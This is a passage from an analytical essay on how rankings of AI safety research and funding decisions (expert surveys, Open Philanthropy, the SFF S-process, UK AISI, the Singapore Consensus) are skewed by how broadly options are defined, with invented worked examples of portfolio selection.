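Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the most important projects tend to need large institutions, government action or deep technical research, while the most cost-effective are shared tools and practices. A national strategy and an online hub are very different in scale, so one would expect a large gap between the rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and the gap doesn't mean that either is wrong. A government deciding what it must eventually do and a small foundation deciding what to fund this year have good reasons to use different lists.

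The denominator largely determines the cost-effectiveness ranking. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives a denominator of about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. The denominators differ several hundredfold, while the importance scores differ only about fivefold. Any mistake in estimating effort or counting existing work could therefore greatly affect the ranking.

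Breadth affects both parts of that denominator. Suppose an area has an importance of 40, an effort of 4 and nine existing efforts, so its score is 40 / (4 × 10) = 1. Someone then divides it in two, and one half has an importance of 20 and four existing efforts. If "effort" means what one new project would take, it stays at 4 and the half scores 20 / (4 × 5) = 1, the same as the whole. If "effort" means the work needed to complete the area, it falls to 2 and the score doubles. Experts who estimate effort have to use the same meaning for every entry, or some entries will gain from being narrow.

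Gekker and colleagues did more than most to distinguish large options from smaller ones. They converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the experts had seen. A project rated 5 counts ten times as much as one rated 4, but only a quarter more on the scale O'Brien and colleagues used. This reduces the problem of a broad agenda having almost the same maximum score as one of its parts.

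The conversion also gives each top rating a lot of influence. If one of 14 experts raises a score from 4 to 5, the average goes up by 6.4. Research on using AI to write more secure code ranked fifth for importance with an average of 41.00, and one such change would have put it first. Gekker and colleagues recognise that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

Gekker and colleagues' final lists also show how merging entries changes a top ten. The team combined three projects on information sharing into one priority area. These were intelligence sharing with AI labs (second for importance), better organisations for sharing information (seventh for importance), and incident reporting (seventh for cost-effectiveness). The merger moved a risk management framework for AI agents from eleventh place into the ten most important, without any change in ratings.

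The merger seems sensible because the three projects are closely related, but the published top tens are no longer simply the ten highest scores. The cost-effectiveness list also omits assessment and auditing protocols, which scored second-highest and were already on the importance list, and includes background checks for staff, which ranked eleventh. A count of top places by theme would therefore partly reflect these editorial choices.

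Irregular sells assessments and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and several of the recommendations could bring it business. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured such outcomes. Interests like these are a reason to decide which entries to merge or exclude before anyone sees the scores, since how entries are divided can affect who benefits from a ranking.

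### Ratings of risks

A larger study from MIT and its partners is a useful comparison, although it ranks risks rather than ways to reduce them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

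For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations continued their current practices:

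| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The categories "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" overlap. Saeri and colleagues explain that the first covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while the second covers harm through misuse, misaligned AI or accident. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong in both.

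If one risk includes every event covered by another, its chance of causing a catastrophe must be at least as high. But a broader research agenda is not necessarily a better use of the next $10 million. A high rating for a broad risk may therefore be correct without helping funders choose between projects.

The study's main finding, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, also depends partly on how the risks are divided. Combining dangerous capabilities with weapons and cyberattacks would make the count 17 of 23. Splitting false information, at 12.8%, into two risks of about 7% each would make it 17 of 25. Either change would lower the count without reducing the danger. Saeri and colleagues caution that 10% is only a reference level, and that they didn't assess the chance of at least one catastrophe across all 24 risks.

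MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* can display ratings for each of the 24 risks or only the averages for the seven domains that contain them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists between two and six risks in each domain. One domain combines dangerous capabilities with a lack of robustness, a lack of transparency, and the welfare of AI systems. Its average can't be higher than the rating of its most severe risk, so the broader view could make dangerous capabilities look less urgent even though the experts' ratings are the same.

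In a separate question, all experts were asked to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%. Because each expert had only three choices, these two overlapping entries may have split the vote. Between 26.8% and 48.4% of experts would have chosen a single combined entry, depending on how many had chosen both.

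Overlap doesn't explain every difference between the answers to this question and the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, whereas everyone chose their top concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks that came easily to mind, or cared about things the severity scale didn't capture.

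The study comes closest to ranking solutions in its estimates of how much practical, affordable safeguards would help. Experts estimated that such safeguards would lower the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about ten percentage points, to 7%, and from dangerous capabilities by a similar amount, to 12%. But each expert could imagine a different package of safeguards, so the figures don't show which ones to fund. Saeri and colleagues also note that high risks have more room to fall.

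Research on a risk may be missing from a ranking even when concern about that risk is high. Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity in the MIT study and second among the top concerns. The 2025 survey's list included ways to reduce the concentration of power in AI, but that sub-area was among the 29 with too few ratings.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies can prove that the breadth of the entries biased the experts. Each study gave all its experts essentially the same list, so we don't know how they would have scored a list that divided the field differently. Recalculating the published results shows how counts and averages change when entries are merged, but it assumes that the ratings would stay the same, which an experiment would need to test.

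A randomised test could use two versions of one list. Both would include the same three other agendas, each on a single line:

| | Interpretability | Domain-specific evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| First group | One line that names all seven sub-areas | Four lines |
| Second group | Seven lines | One line that names all four sub-areas |

Each area is listed on one line for one group and on several for the other, so a general preference for interpretability or evaluation couldn't explain the result. Both versions name every sub-area, so any difference would come from the separate lines and not from reminders of what an area contains.

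The experts would first divide 100 points among the lines. If the list made no difference, interpretability would receive about the same total from both groups. If people gave every line an equal share, interpretability would receive 12.5 points from the first group and about 64 from the second. The actual result would probably fall between these two cases, and a larger gap between the groups would mean a more serious problem.

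Other randomly chosen groups would rate each line separately from 1 to 5, using the same statement about another $10 million over two years. This matters because the 2025 survey used separate ratings, and the experiments on dividing a fixed total don't show that such ratings would change. The organisers should decide in advance how to combine the ratings of an area's parts, since using the average could lead to a different conclusion from using the maximum.

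A survey could also test how much ratings depend on which projects respondents imagine would be funded. One group would rate interpretability as a whole, and another would rate only probes that detect deception. Half of each group would see only the description, while the other half would also read which projects the money would fund. If the gap between the two groups' ratings were very different among respondents who knew the projects, much of the gap among the others probably came from the projects they had imagined.

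The test would need two groups of about 36 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in point totals, assuming a standard deviation of 15 and the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a half-point difference on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1, would take about 63 experts per group. The 53 experts in the 2025 survey would be too few for either comparison, but a panel the size of MIT's would be enough for both.

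A difference between the groups would show that the list affected the answers, but not which answers were better. To help judge that, the organisers could afterwards ask everyone to compare the same few projects at the same cost. If the groups agreed about the projects but had given interpretability very different totals, a funder would have good reason to trust the project comparisons over either total.

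## Case reports: how funders and AI labs compare safety work

Experts who answer a survey don't have to pay for anything they rate. Funders do, and what they usually pay for is a grant to a particular team. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a public table of funders in the field, lists how much each one gave in 2025 and, for some, how many grants they made. Dividing the first figure by the second shows how much the size of a grant varies:

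| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Manifund, an online funding platform | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving but spent less than a sixtieth as much. The number of interpretability grants across all three funders would therefore be a poor measure of how much funding interpretability receives.

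### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it was most eager to fund and put a dagger beside three others to warn applicants that it would have a high bar for proposals in those areas.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | High bar |
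|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning (finding and fixing failures by attacking models) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The number of areas in a cluster doesn't match the funder's enthusiasm for it. Model transparency, which includes most of the interpretability work, has the most areas but only one star. The call reserved no money for any area or cluster, so dividing transparency into seven areas couldn't directly increase its budget. The division may still have affected who applied, because Open Philanthropy gave priority to proposals that fitted one of the 21 areas.

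The three high-bar areas are all broad: more transparent architectures (new kinds of language model that are easier to interpret), conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI, and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence (entirely new research agendas). If seven of the 21 areas count as broad, three daggers placed at random would all land on broad areas less than 3% of the time. But anyone who decides which areas are broad after seeing the daggers may be influenced by them.

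Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew and was not a list of the objectively most important directions. It also said that reasoning well about future risks and the most promising approaches is extremely challenging. An evaluator's estimate of a moonshot's value is therefore likely to be noisy. Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse discounts noisy estimates more heavily, and a high bar has roughly the same effect.

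Breadth alone doesn't explain the marks either. "Applications of white-box techniques" has a star, although it ranges from steering models to removing dangerous knowledge from them. The theoretical study of inductive biases, which covers why models generalise well or poorly, is also broad and has no mark. The daggers may show caution about speculative work more than a dislike of broad work, but three daggers are too few to tell.

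Some of the areas overlap, so the same project could fall under headings with different marks:

| Project | One possible area | Another possible area |
|---|---|---|
| A probe that catches harmful actions | Activation monitoring (no mark) | Applications of white-box techniques (star) |
| Using interpretability to remove dangerous knowledge | Robust unlearning (no mark) | Applications of white-box techniques (star) |
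| A model that does most of its reasoning in written steps | Externalizing reasoning (no mark) | More transparent architectures (dagger) |

An evaluator who relied on the marks would treat a probe project as a favourite under one heading and as an ordinary application under the other. The third project could be treated as ordinary or face a high bar. That difference may be justified, because Open Philanthropy wanted architecture projects to build a model at least as good as Pythia, a family of open research models, which is a demanding goal for a small team.

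The marks probably mattered less once evaluators had a specific plan to read, because Open Philanthropy funded proposals rather than areas. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and evaluators invited some of them to submit a research plan and budget. Evaluators discussed larger requests at greater length. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, so $40 million could fund anywhere from eight to 800 grants.

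Proposals could also differ greatly in breadth. Open Philanthropy expected to decide faster on some requests for research expenses, and it set a higher bar for new organisations. This could put broad proposals at a disadvantage, or it could be a sensible response to the risk that a new organisation fails. Telling which would require the evaluators' scores for successful and rejected proposals.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

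The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises funders, mainly the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. Its grant evaluators, called recommenders, compare applications using the "S-process" (short for "simulation process") rather than relying on a single ranking. An application can come from a large institute, one team within an organisation, or a programme led by a single researcher.

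For each application, a recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that an algorithm then has the recommenders take turns giving money to whichever application has the highest marginal value by their own estimates. Each turn allocates $1,000, according to *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* by the blogger Zvi (2024), who was a recommender in 2021 and 2024. The funders decide how much money each recommender directs and can adjust the final amounts.

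Suppose a recommender has $300,000 for two applicants. The first dollar to an interpretability institute would do 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. Each dollar to a probe project would do 8 units of good up to $100,000 and none after that. The institute gets the first $200,000, at which point its next dollar would also do 8 units. The probe project gets the remaining $100,000. The recommender can divide the money this way without deciding which applicant ranks higher overall.

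This method can handle options of unequal breadth, much as the Cross-Cause Fund does when it compares whole funds, but only if recommenders scale their estimates to the size of each application. Suppose the institute divides itself into two equal halves that apply separately:

| How the institute applies | Institute's total | Probe project |
|---|---|---|
| One application, with value reaching zero at $1 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
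| Two applications, each reaching zero at $500,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Two applications, each reaching zero at $1 million | $300,000 | $0 |

In the last row, the recommender applies the estimates that were right for the whole to each half. The institute gains $100,000 and the probe project loses all its funding.

A similar mistake may have happened in 2026. *SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by one of that year's recommenders, reports that a colleague's first estimates assigned no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. Under those estimates, the colleague would have given an organisation at most $1.7 million if it submitted one application, but up to $5.1 million if it submitted three. The colleague raised the limit for some applicants after the essay's author objected. A commenter who might have been that colleague replied that the figures made more sense in context.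 One disputed example can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that discussion between recommenders can catch it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows large organisations to submit several applications, but its 2026 guidance requires each to come from a distinct lab or project with its own plan for impact. In 2025, Rethink Priorities had separate entries for its AI strategy team ($28,000) and its worldview investigation team ($166,000). RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center had one entry, for $1,022,000. The published amounts don't show whether either organisation would have received more by dividing its work differently.

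An earlier version of the S-process gave applicants a reason to make their projects look bigger, because a larger request could make the same amount of money look more valuable. In 2021, recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the last useful dollar, and how sharply the line between them curved. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 and the value falls in a straight line to zero at the amount requested. After the first $50,000, another dollar is worth 5 if the applicant asked for $100,000, but 9 if the applicant asked for $500,000.

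By 2024, recommenders could describe the value of money as a series of straight line segments, for example by giving the first $100,000 a high value and everything after it little or none. Zvi checked whether each request was a reasonable size and tried not to reward aggressive ones. He thought asking for more still helped applicants, but less than before.

### Enthusiasm, categories and limited time

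The S-process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. In 2025, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, received a recommendation of $1,607,000. One three-person track of recommenders accounted for 97% of it.

This can get an unusual project funded when a vote or an average would reject it. It also increases the risk from the optimizer's curse. If 12 recommenders make independent errors of equal size, their highest estimate for an application will be too high by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Discussion may reduce the number of independent errors. The fund also allocated about a tenth of the 2025 total through a "synthetic mean recommender", which averages everyone's estimates.

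Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an unusually clear example of how the same grants can support opposite conclusions. The round had a main track and two smaller ones, for projects that promote freedom or fairness. Recommenders on any track could fund applications from the others. The announcement divides the $34.33 million in two ways:

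| Track | By the recommenders' track | By the track that applicants chose |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | $13.99 million | $1.11 million |
| Fairness | $1.80 million | $3.60 million |
| Both freedom and fairness | – | $10.71 million |
| Main track, or neither | $14.97 million | $18.91 million |
| Synthetic mean recommender | $3.58 million | – |

Recommenders on the freedom track directed almost eight times as much money as those on the fairness track, but applications aimed only at fairness received over three times as much as those aimed only at freedom. The fund noted that the tracks had become less meaningful because recommenders crossed their boundaries so often.

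These results are also evidence against a strong habit of dividing money equally. The fund had expected to distribute $2–4 million through each of the two smaller tracks, but Tallinn ultimately gave their recommenders very different amounts. For 2026, the fund again planned $2–4 million each for freedom and fairness, and the same for each of three separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The 2025 totals suggest that the final amounts may differ even though the five planned ranges are identical.

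The three themed rounds are separated more strictly. Each has its own recommenders, who consider only applications submitted to their theme. Once the budgets are fixed, nobody compares the last funded climate project with the first unfunded animal welfare project.

Categories can also influence decisions when recommenders have little time to examine each application. In 2024, Zvi had well over 100 applications and read most of them only once. One of Zvi's biggest decisions was to give much lower priority to all programmes that recruit or train people, partly because other recommenders were likely to favour them. An excellent training programme could therefore lose out because of its category. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, recommenders in 2026 had an hour to look over 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in each, which is about 20 seconds per application. The organisers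 replied in the comments that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of them.

In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund used the recommenders' estimates after the round to simulate what it would recommend with a larger budget. A simple ranking would show which applicant comes next, but not whether another $100,000 should go to a new applicant or one that already has a grant.

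*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), written later by someone outside the fund, sorts the 2025 grantees by cause and puts about 86% of the money under AI. It assigns each organisation to one or two causes. This helps other donors see where the money went, but it doesn't mean that the recommenders ever compared AI as a whole with biosecurity as a whole.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which combines money from governments, companies and philanthropists. The project begins with two very broad challenges, which UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes as preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt to, and designing systems that don't attempt such actions.

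*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists research areas under these challenges and groups some of them by academic field, such as information theory. The money goes to individual projects, which typically receive £50,000 to £1 million each, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Members of AISI's alignment team can also support a project throughout.

The fund began with more than £15 million and later grew to £27 million. In the first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and announced an initial 60 grantees.

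AISI chose research areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates, so its list doesn't rank the whole field, and a valuable area might be missing because it already gets plenty of attention. The list also covers some areas in more detail than others. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of the questions about alignment concern scalable oversight and debate, and AISI planned to describe other areas in similar detail later. Counting the questions would therefore overstate how much AISI prefers those two topics.

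Extra detail could still affect where the money goes, because ready-made questions are easier to turn into proposals. Suppose one area attracts 90 proposals and another attracts 30, of equal average quality. If AISI funds the best 12, about nine will come from the first area, even if no reviewer prefers it. AISI reduced this risk by inviting proposals on problems outside its list and suggesting that applicants look at lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for ideas.

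### The Singapore Consensus

Casper and Mindermann (2026) coordinated *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers, AI companies and government institutes. The contributors discussed and revised a shared draft but did not score the options. The report is meant to inform those who commit money or staff, but does not commit any itself.

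The 2025 edition had three pillars: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition added a fourth, societal resilience, which covers preparing society for AI failures and misuse. Casper and Mindermann explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough, and that they made resilience a separate pillar to emphasise its importance.

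A government that divided its budget equally among the pillars would now give each of the original three 25% instead of 33%. The incidents are new evidence and may justify some shift towards resilience, but they don't show that it should get exactly a quarter of the budget.

The contributors also regrouped the same research into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. Each area has a list of urgent research directions, with references to sections of the main report. Counting these references gives a very different impression of the four pillars:

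| Pillar | Policy areas that refer to it (out of seven) |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 |
| Development | 6 |
| Control | 2 |
| Societal resilience | 7 |

Monitoring the wider AI ecosystem is one section of the main report, but it appears in six of the seven policy areas, while the section on assessing loss-of-control risk appears in only one. These counts depend partly on how the policy areas are divided, so they don't show that monitoring is six times as important. Four of the areas are mainly about misuse or harm to users, and control research would appear more often in a list that divided loss of control into several areas.

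The report doesn't rank the pillars, which makes sense because they are meant to work together as layers of defence. Suppose better development and control measures would each prevent 90% of the accidents that would otherwise happen. Out of 100 accidents, whichever is added first prevents 90, and the other prevents nine more. Either pillar can therefore look ten times as valuable as the other, depending on which one the person ranking them assumes is already in place.

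### One $10 billion option

In 2026, RAND researchers assessed a $10 billion national programme of research on making AI trustworthy, a single option far larger than any of the grants above. They used break-even analysis to examine whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, according to a summary on Society Speaks' Dutch-language discussion page, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026).

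Break-even analysis asks how effective a programme must be to cover its cost. In a simple version, with other benefits left out,

required reduction in the chance of a disaster = cost of the programme ÷ cost of the disaster

A $10 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, or the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.5 points. These disaster costs are illustrative. A break-even figure is useful when nobody can estimate the programme's effect precisely, because it may be easier to judge whether the effect would exceed a low threshold.

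A broad programme can pass this test even if most of it is worthless. Suppose it has ten parts costing $1 billion each. One part lowers the chance of the $20 trillion disaster by 0.06 percentage points, an expected benefit of $12 billion, and the other nine do nothing. The whole programme passes, although the one useful part would achieve the same result for a tenth of the money. The programme would still break even with another $2 billion of useless work added.

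Break-even analysis therefore suits a legislature deciding whether to have a national programme. It compares the programme with not spending the money, so a good result doesn't show whether the programme is better than a $1 billion alternative or how to divide the $10 billion among agendas.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies' published research plans show more about how they classify safety work than about how they choose between projects. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Its first line of defence against misalignment is training models to behave well, and its second is using safeguards such as monitoring to limit the harm if training fails. As with the pillars of the Singapore Consensus, the value of each line depends on how well the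 other works.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) suggests topics to the wider research community, grouping narrower entries under broad headings such as AI control. Anthropic lists activation monitoring, which includes the use of probes, under AI control, while Open Philanthropy lists it under model transparency. A count of how many control or transparency projects each organisation supports would depend partly on where it classifies activation monitoring.

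Neither document scores the options or breaks down staff and computing power by research area. A topic that Anthropic recommends to others might be one of its own top priorities, or one it hopes somebody else will work on. The companies' internal comparisons are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether managers compare whole teams, individual projects or the next person to hire. Records from before and after a company split up a safety team would help show whether the split changed how much staff and computing power the work received. They would be especially useful if they also listed the projects each team had proposed.

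## Ways to make options comparable, and their limits

Suppose a safety funder has $6 million to spend over two years and wants to rank interpretability, deception probes, dangerous-capability evaluations, tests for biological-weapons capability, and debate. The two broad options contain these invented projects:

| Project | Area | Cost | Good done | Good per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probes | Interpretability | $1 million | 8 | 8 |
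| Circuit tracing | Interpretability | $5 million | 16 | 3.2 |
| Shared research tools | Interpretability | $4 million | 6 | 1.5 |
| Biological-weapons tests | Evaluations | $2 million | 14 | 7 |
| Cyberattack tests | Evaluations | $2 million | 8 | 4 |
| Self-copying tests | Evaluations | $4 million | 4 | 1 |
| Debate | Debate | $3 million | 15 | 5 |

Debate does no good until it has its full $3 million, because a smaller trial couldn't show whether it works. The other projects do good in proportion to the money they receive, up to their full cost.

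A panel has ranked the five options by the total good each would do: interpretability (30), evaluations (26), debate (15), biological-weapons tests (14) and probes (8). If the funder gave all $6 million to interpretability, and its managers spread the money in proportion to each project's cost, the grant would do 18 units of good.

### State the same budget, period and margin

The simplest remedy is to ask what each option would do with the same extra money over the same two years, on top of what other funders already plan to spend. The answer depends on how much money that is:

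| Rank | Panel's order | With $1 million each | With $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpretability (30) | Probes (8) | Debate (15) |
| 2 | Evaluations (26) | Biological-weapons tests (7) | Biological-weapons tests (14) |
| 3 | Debate (15) | Evaluations (3.25) | Evaluations (9.75) |
| 4 | Biological-weapons tests (14) | Interpretability (3) | Interpretability (9) |
| 5 | Probes (8) | Debate (0) | Probes (8) |

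Debate ranks last under a small budget because it is worthwhile only at scale, but under a larger budget, probes rank last because they can use only a third of the money.

The Copenhagen Consensus, in which economists rank ways to help the world, has used this remedy on a very large scale. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Giving aid effectively*, its first panel narrowed a long list of global problems to ten challenges, then ranked specific projects by benefit-cost ratio under a $50 billion budget. Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* describes the second exercise, which assumed an extra $75 billion and put every challenge on an equal footing.

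In *Seeking a global solution* (2004), the economist Jeffrey Sachs objected that the first exercise's small budget favoured cheap schemes over larger ones. He also thought rich countries had already promised enough to pay for both small water projects and long-term work on climate change. The 2025 expert survey's $10 million test has the same weakness. Nobody seems to have tested whether experts rank research more accurately when they all assume the same budget.

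### Rank within levels, then allocate between them

The funder could instead rank agendas only against agendas and techniques only against techniques, much as health researchers do with the CHNRI method. The panel's order then becomes two lists:

- agendas: interpretability, evaluations
- techniques: debate, biological-weapons tests, probes

Interpretability no longer ranks above its own probes, but the funder still has to divide the money between the lists. If it gives $3 million to the top entry on each list, interpretability does 9 units of good and debate does 15, for a total of 24. If it instead spends the whole $6 million on the three techniques, it can fund all of them and do 37 units of good, so the split between the lists matters more here than the order within them.

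Sorting options by subject can also make them easier to compare. Liesiö, Salo and colleagues (2021) note in *Portfolio decision analysis* that projects within one area of responsibility tend to be relatively alike. But as the applied value trees showed, people who weight a hierarchy level by level may pay too little attention to how much each branch contains. No controlled study seems to have compared sorting by subject with using a single mixed list.

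### Report the average, the spread and the best identifiable project

A single score for an area hides the differences between its projects. The funder could report three figures for good done per $1 million, assuming it pays each project's full cost:

| Area | Average | Range | Best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3 | 1.5 to 8 | Probes (8) |
| Evaluations | 3.25 | 1 to 7 | Biological-weapons tests (7) |
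| Debate | 5 | – | Debate (5) |

Debate ranks first by average project and last by best project, and interpretability is the reverse. A ranking should use the best project only if the funder can identify it beforehand. If the funder can see that the shared tools are weak but can't tell whether probes or circuit tracing is better, it should expect $1 million spent on interpretability to yield 5.6, less than the 7 from biological-weapons tests.

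The range in the table shows how projects differ, but a funder also needs to know how unsure the raters are about each one. Asking raters for lower and upper estimates doesn't remove partition dependence. But *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports studies in which some people gave ranges wide enough to cover the estimates implied by both the suggested categories and the correct ones when the two conflicted, so an unusually wide range can be a useful warning. These studies concerned probabilities, and no study seems to have tested whether seeing a range helps funders choose better.

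### Write descriptions of equal detail

Suppose raters estimate the good done per $1 million, but the descriptions are vague, so they picture probes when they read "interpretability" and a typical project when they read "evaluations". Interpretability then ties with probes for first place at 8, and evaluations come last at 3.25. If every description names the projects, their costs and how the money would be divided, interpretability's score falls to 3, putting it last. The other four keep their order.

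Equal detail can correct this kind of misunderstanding, but the way a list groups its entries may still influence people. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein asked 299 people to choose one item from each of four menus. Participants knew that some of them would receive one of their choices. Each menu had six items in two categories of three, with one category's items on separate lines and the other's together on a single line.

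Both versions of the menu named all six items, but people were 36 percentage points more likely to choose from a category when its items were on separate lines. On a menu of charities, 85.4% chose an animal charity when each animal charity had its own line, compared with 52.9% when they shared one. People were choosing a single item, so a habit of dividing money evenly can't explain the result. In later experiments, Tannenbaum and colleagues found support for a different explanation, that people take separate lines as a sign of what others usually choose.

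A safety panel that asks each member to name one top priority could therefore favour the area with the most entries on its list, even if the list describes every project equally well. Experts may be less easily influenced than people choosing films and magazines, but they also have reason to care what their colleagues consider important.

### Regroup the list and see what survives

The funder can also ask for the same judgement with the field divided differently. Suppose a panel divides 100 points according to total good, first among the three areas and then among the seven projects. If its members start from equal shares and adjust halfway towards their real views, the areas receive:

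| Area | Three lines | Seven lines |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 37.8 | 42.6 |
| Evaluations | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| Debate | 27.2 | 17.7 |

The order of the areas stays the same, but debate's share changes. On the longer list, biological-weapons tests get 17.0 points and probes get 12.8, so all five original options keep the panel's order. The order passes the test even though options still rank higher for being large. Regrouping can show that a result depends on the list, but not that the panel is answering the right question.

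An analyst can also estimate the panel's real views by comparing scores from two versions of the list. Under the adjustment formula, debate's score should fall by (1 − a) × (33.3 − 14.3) when the list goes from three lines to seven. It fell by 9.5, so a is 0.5. Subtracting the equal-share component from debate's three-line score and dividing by a gives (27.2 − 16.7) / 0.5 = 21 points, which matches debate's true share of 15 out of 71.

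Researchers have tried similar corrections on probability estimates. A grant summary on Grantome describes asking people several questions with different categories, then estimating their actual beliefs and how strongly other numbers influenced their answers. The analysis found partition dependence for most questions and people. It also found that earlier answers affected later ones, so it would be safer to give the two versions of a list to separate groups. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* analysed two data sets and found that the influence of such numbers persisted even with careful questionnaires, so careful design may not be enough.

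*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a simpler correction and reports preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) argues for a model that separates the beliefs people report from the ones they hold. All of this work concerns probabilities, and nobody seems to have tried such corrections on rankings of research.

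### Choose a portfolio of projects

With portfolio decision analysis, a funder doesn't need to rank areas at all. It looks for the set of projects that would do the most good within its budget. In outline, the funder:

1. defines packages of work that somebody could actually carry out, none of which contains another
2. multiplies each package's benefit by its chance of success
3. divides the result by the cost
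4. funds packages in that order until the money runs out

In the example, removing interpretability and evaluations from the list leaves the seven projects. If "good done" already accounts for the chance of failure, the funder chooses probes, biological-weapons tests and debate, which together cost exactly $6 million and do 37 units of good. If it ranked the projects by benefit alone, it would fund circuit tracing first, have only enough left for probes, and do 24 units of good.

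Ranking by benefit alone is apparently common. Phillips and Bana e Costa (2007), in *Transparent prioritisation, budgeting and resource allocation with multi-criteria decision analysis*, write that none of the more than 70 organisations they had worked with already ranked its investments by benefit per unit of cost. They compare the two methods on 59 real projects with the same budget. Ranking by benefit alone funded six projects with a combined benefit of about 40, while ranking by benefit per unit of cost funded many more, with a combined benefit of about 75. Wilson, Rees and Fordham (2006), in *Developing a prioritisation framework in an English Primary Care Trust*, make the same criticism of weighted benefit scores in local healthcare.

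Choosing projects by ratio can miss the best combination when projects can't be partly funded. With $4 million, a funder following the ratio would choose probes and biological-weapons tests, which do 22 units of good, although probes and debate would do 23. Software can search the possible combinations, and most of the 148 articles that Liesiö and colleagues reviewed use some form of mathematical optimisation. Some models also allow several funding levels for each project, which serves a similar purpose to the value curves in the S-process.

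A less obvious problem is where to put zero on the scale. Direct rating usually gives the best option 100 and the worst 0, but when choosing a portfolio, zero has to mean not doing the project. Liesiö and colleagues credit Clemen and Smith (2009) with showing that the usual practice can lead to wrong recommendations.

In the example, self-copying tests do 4 units of good but would score 0. Probes would score 33 and biological-weapons tests 83, so biological-weapons tests would overtake probes per $1 million, by 42 to 33. If probes were split into two equal projects, each would do 4 units of good and score 0, even though probes are the best use of money on the list. The scale penalises narrow entries the most because it subtracts the same amount from every entry.

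### Eight years at Allergan

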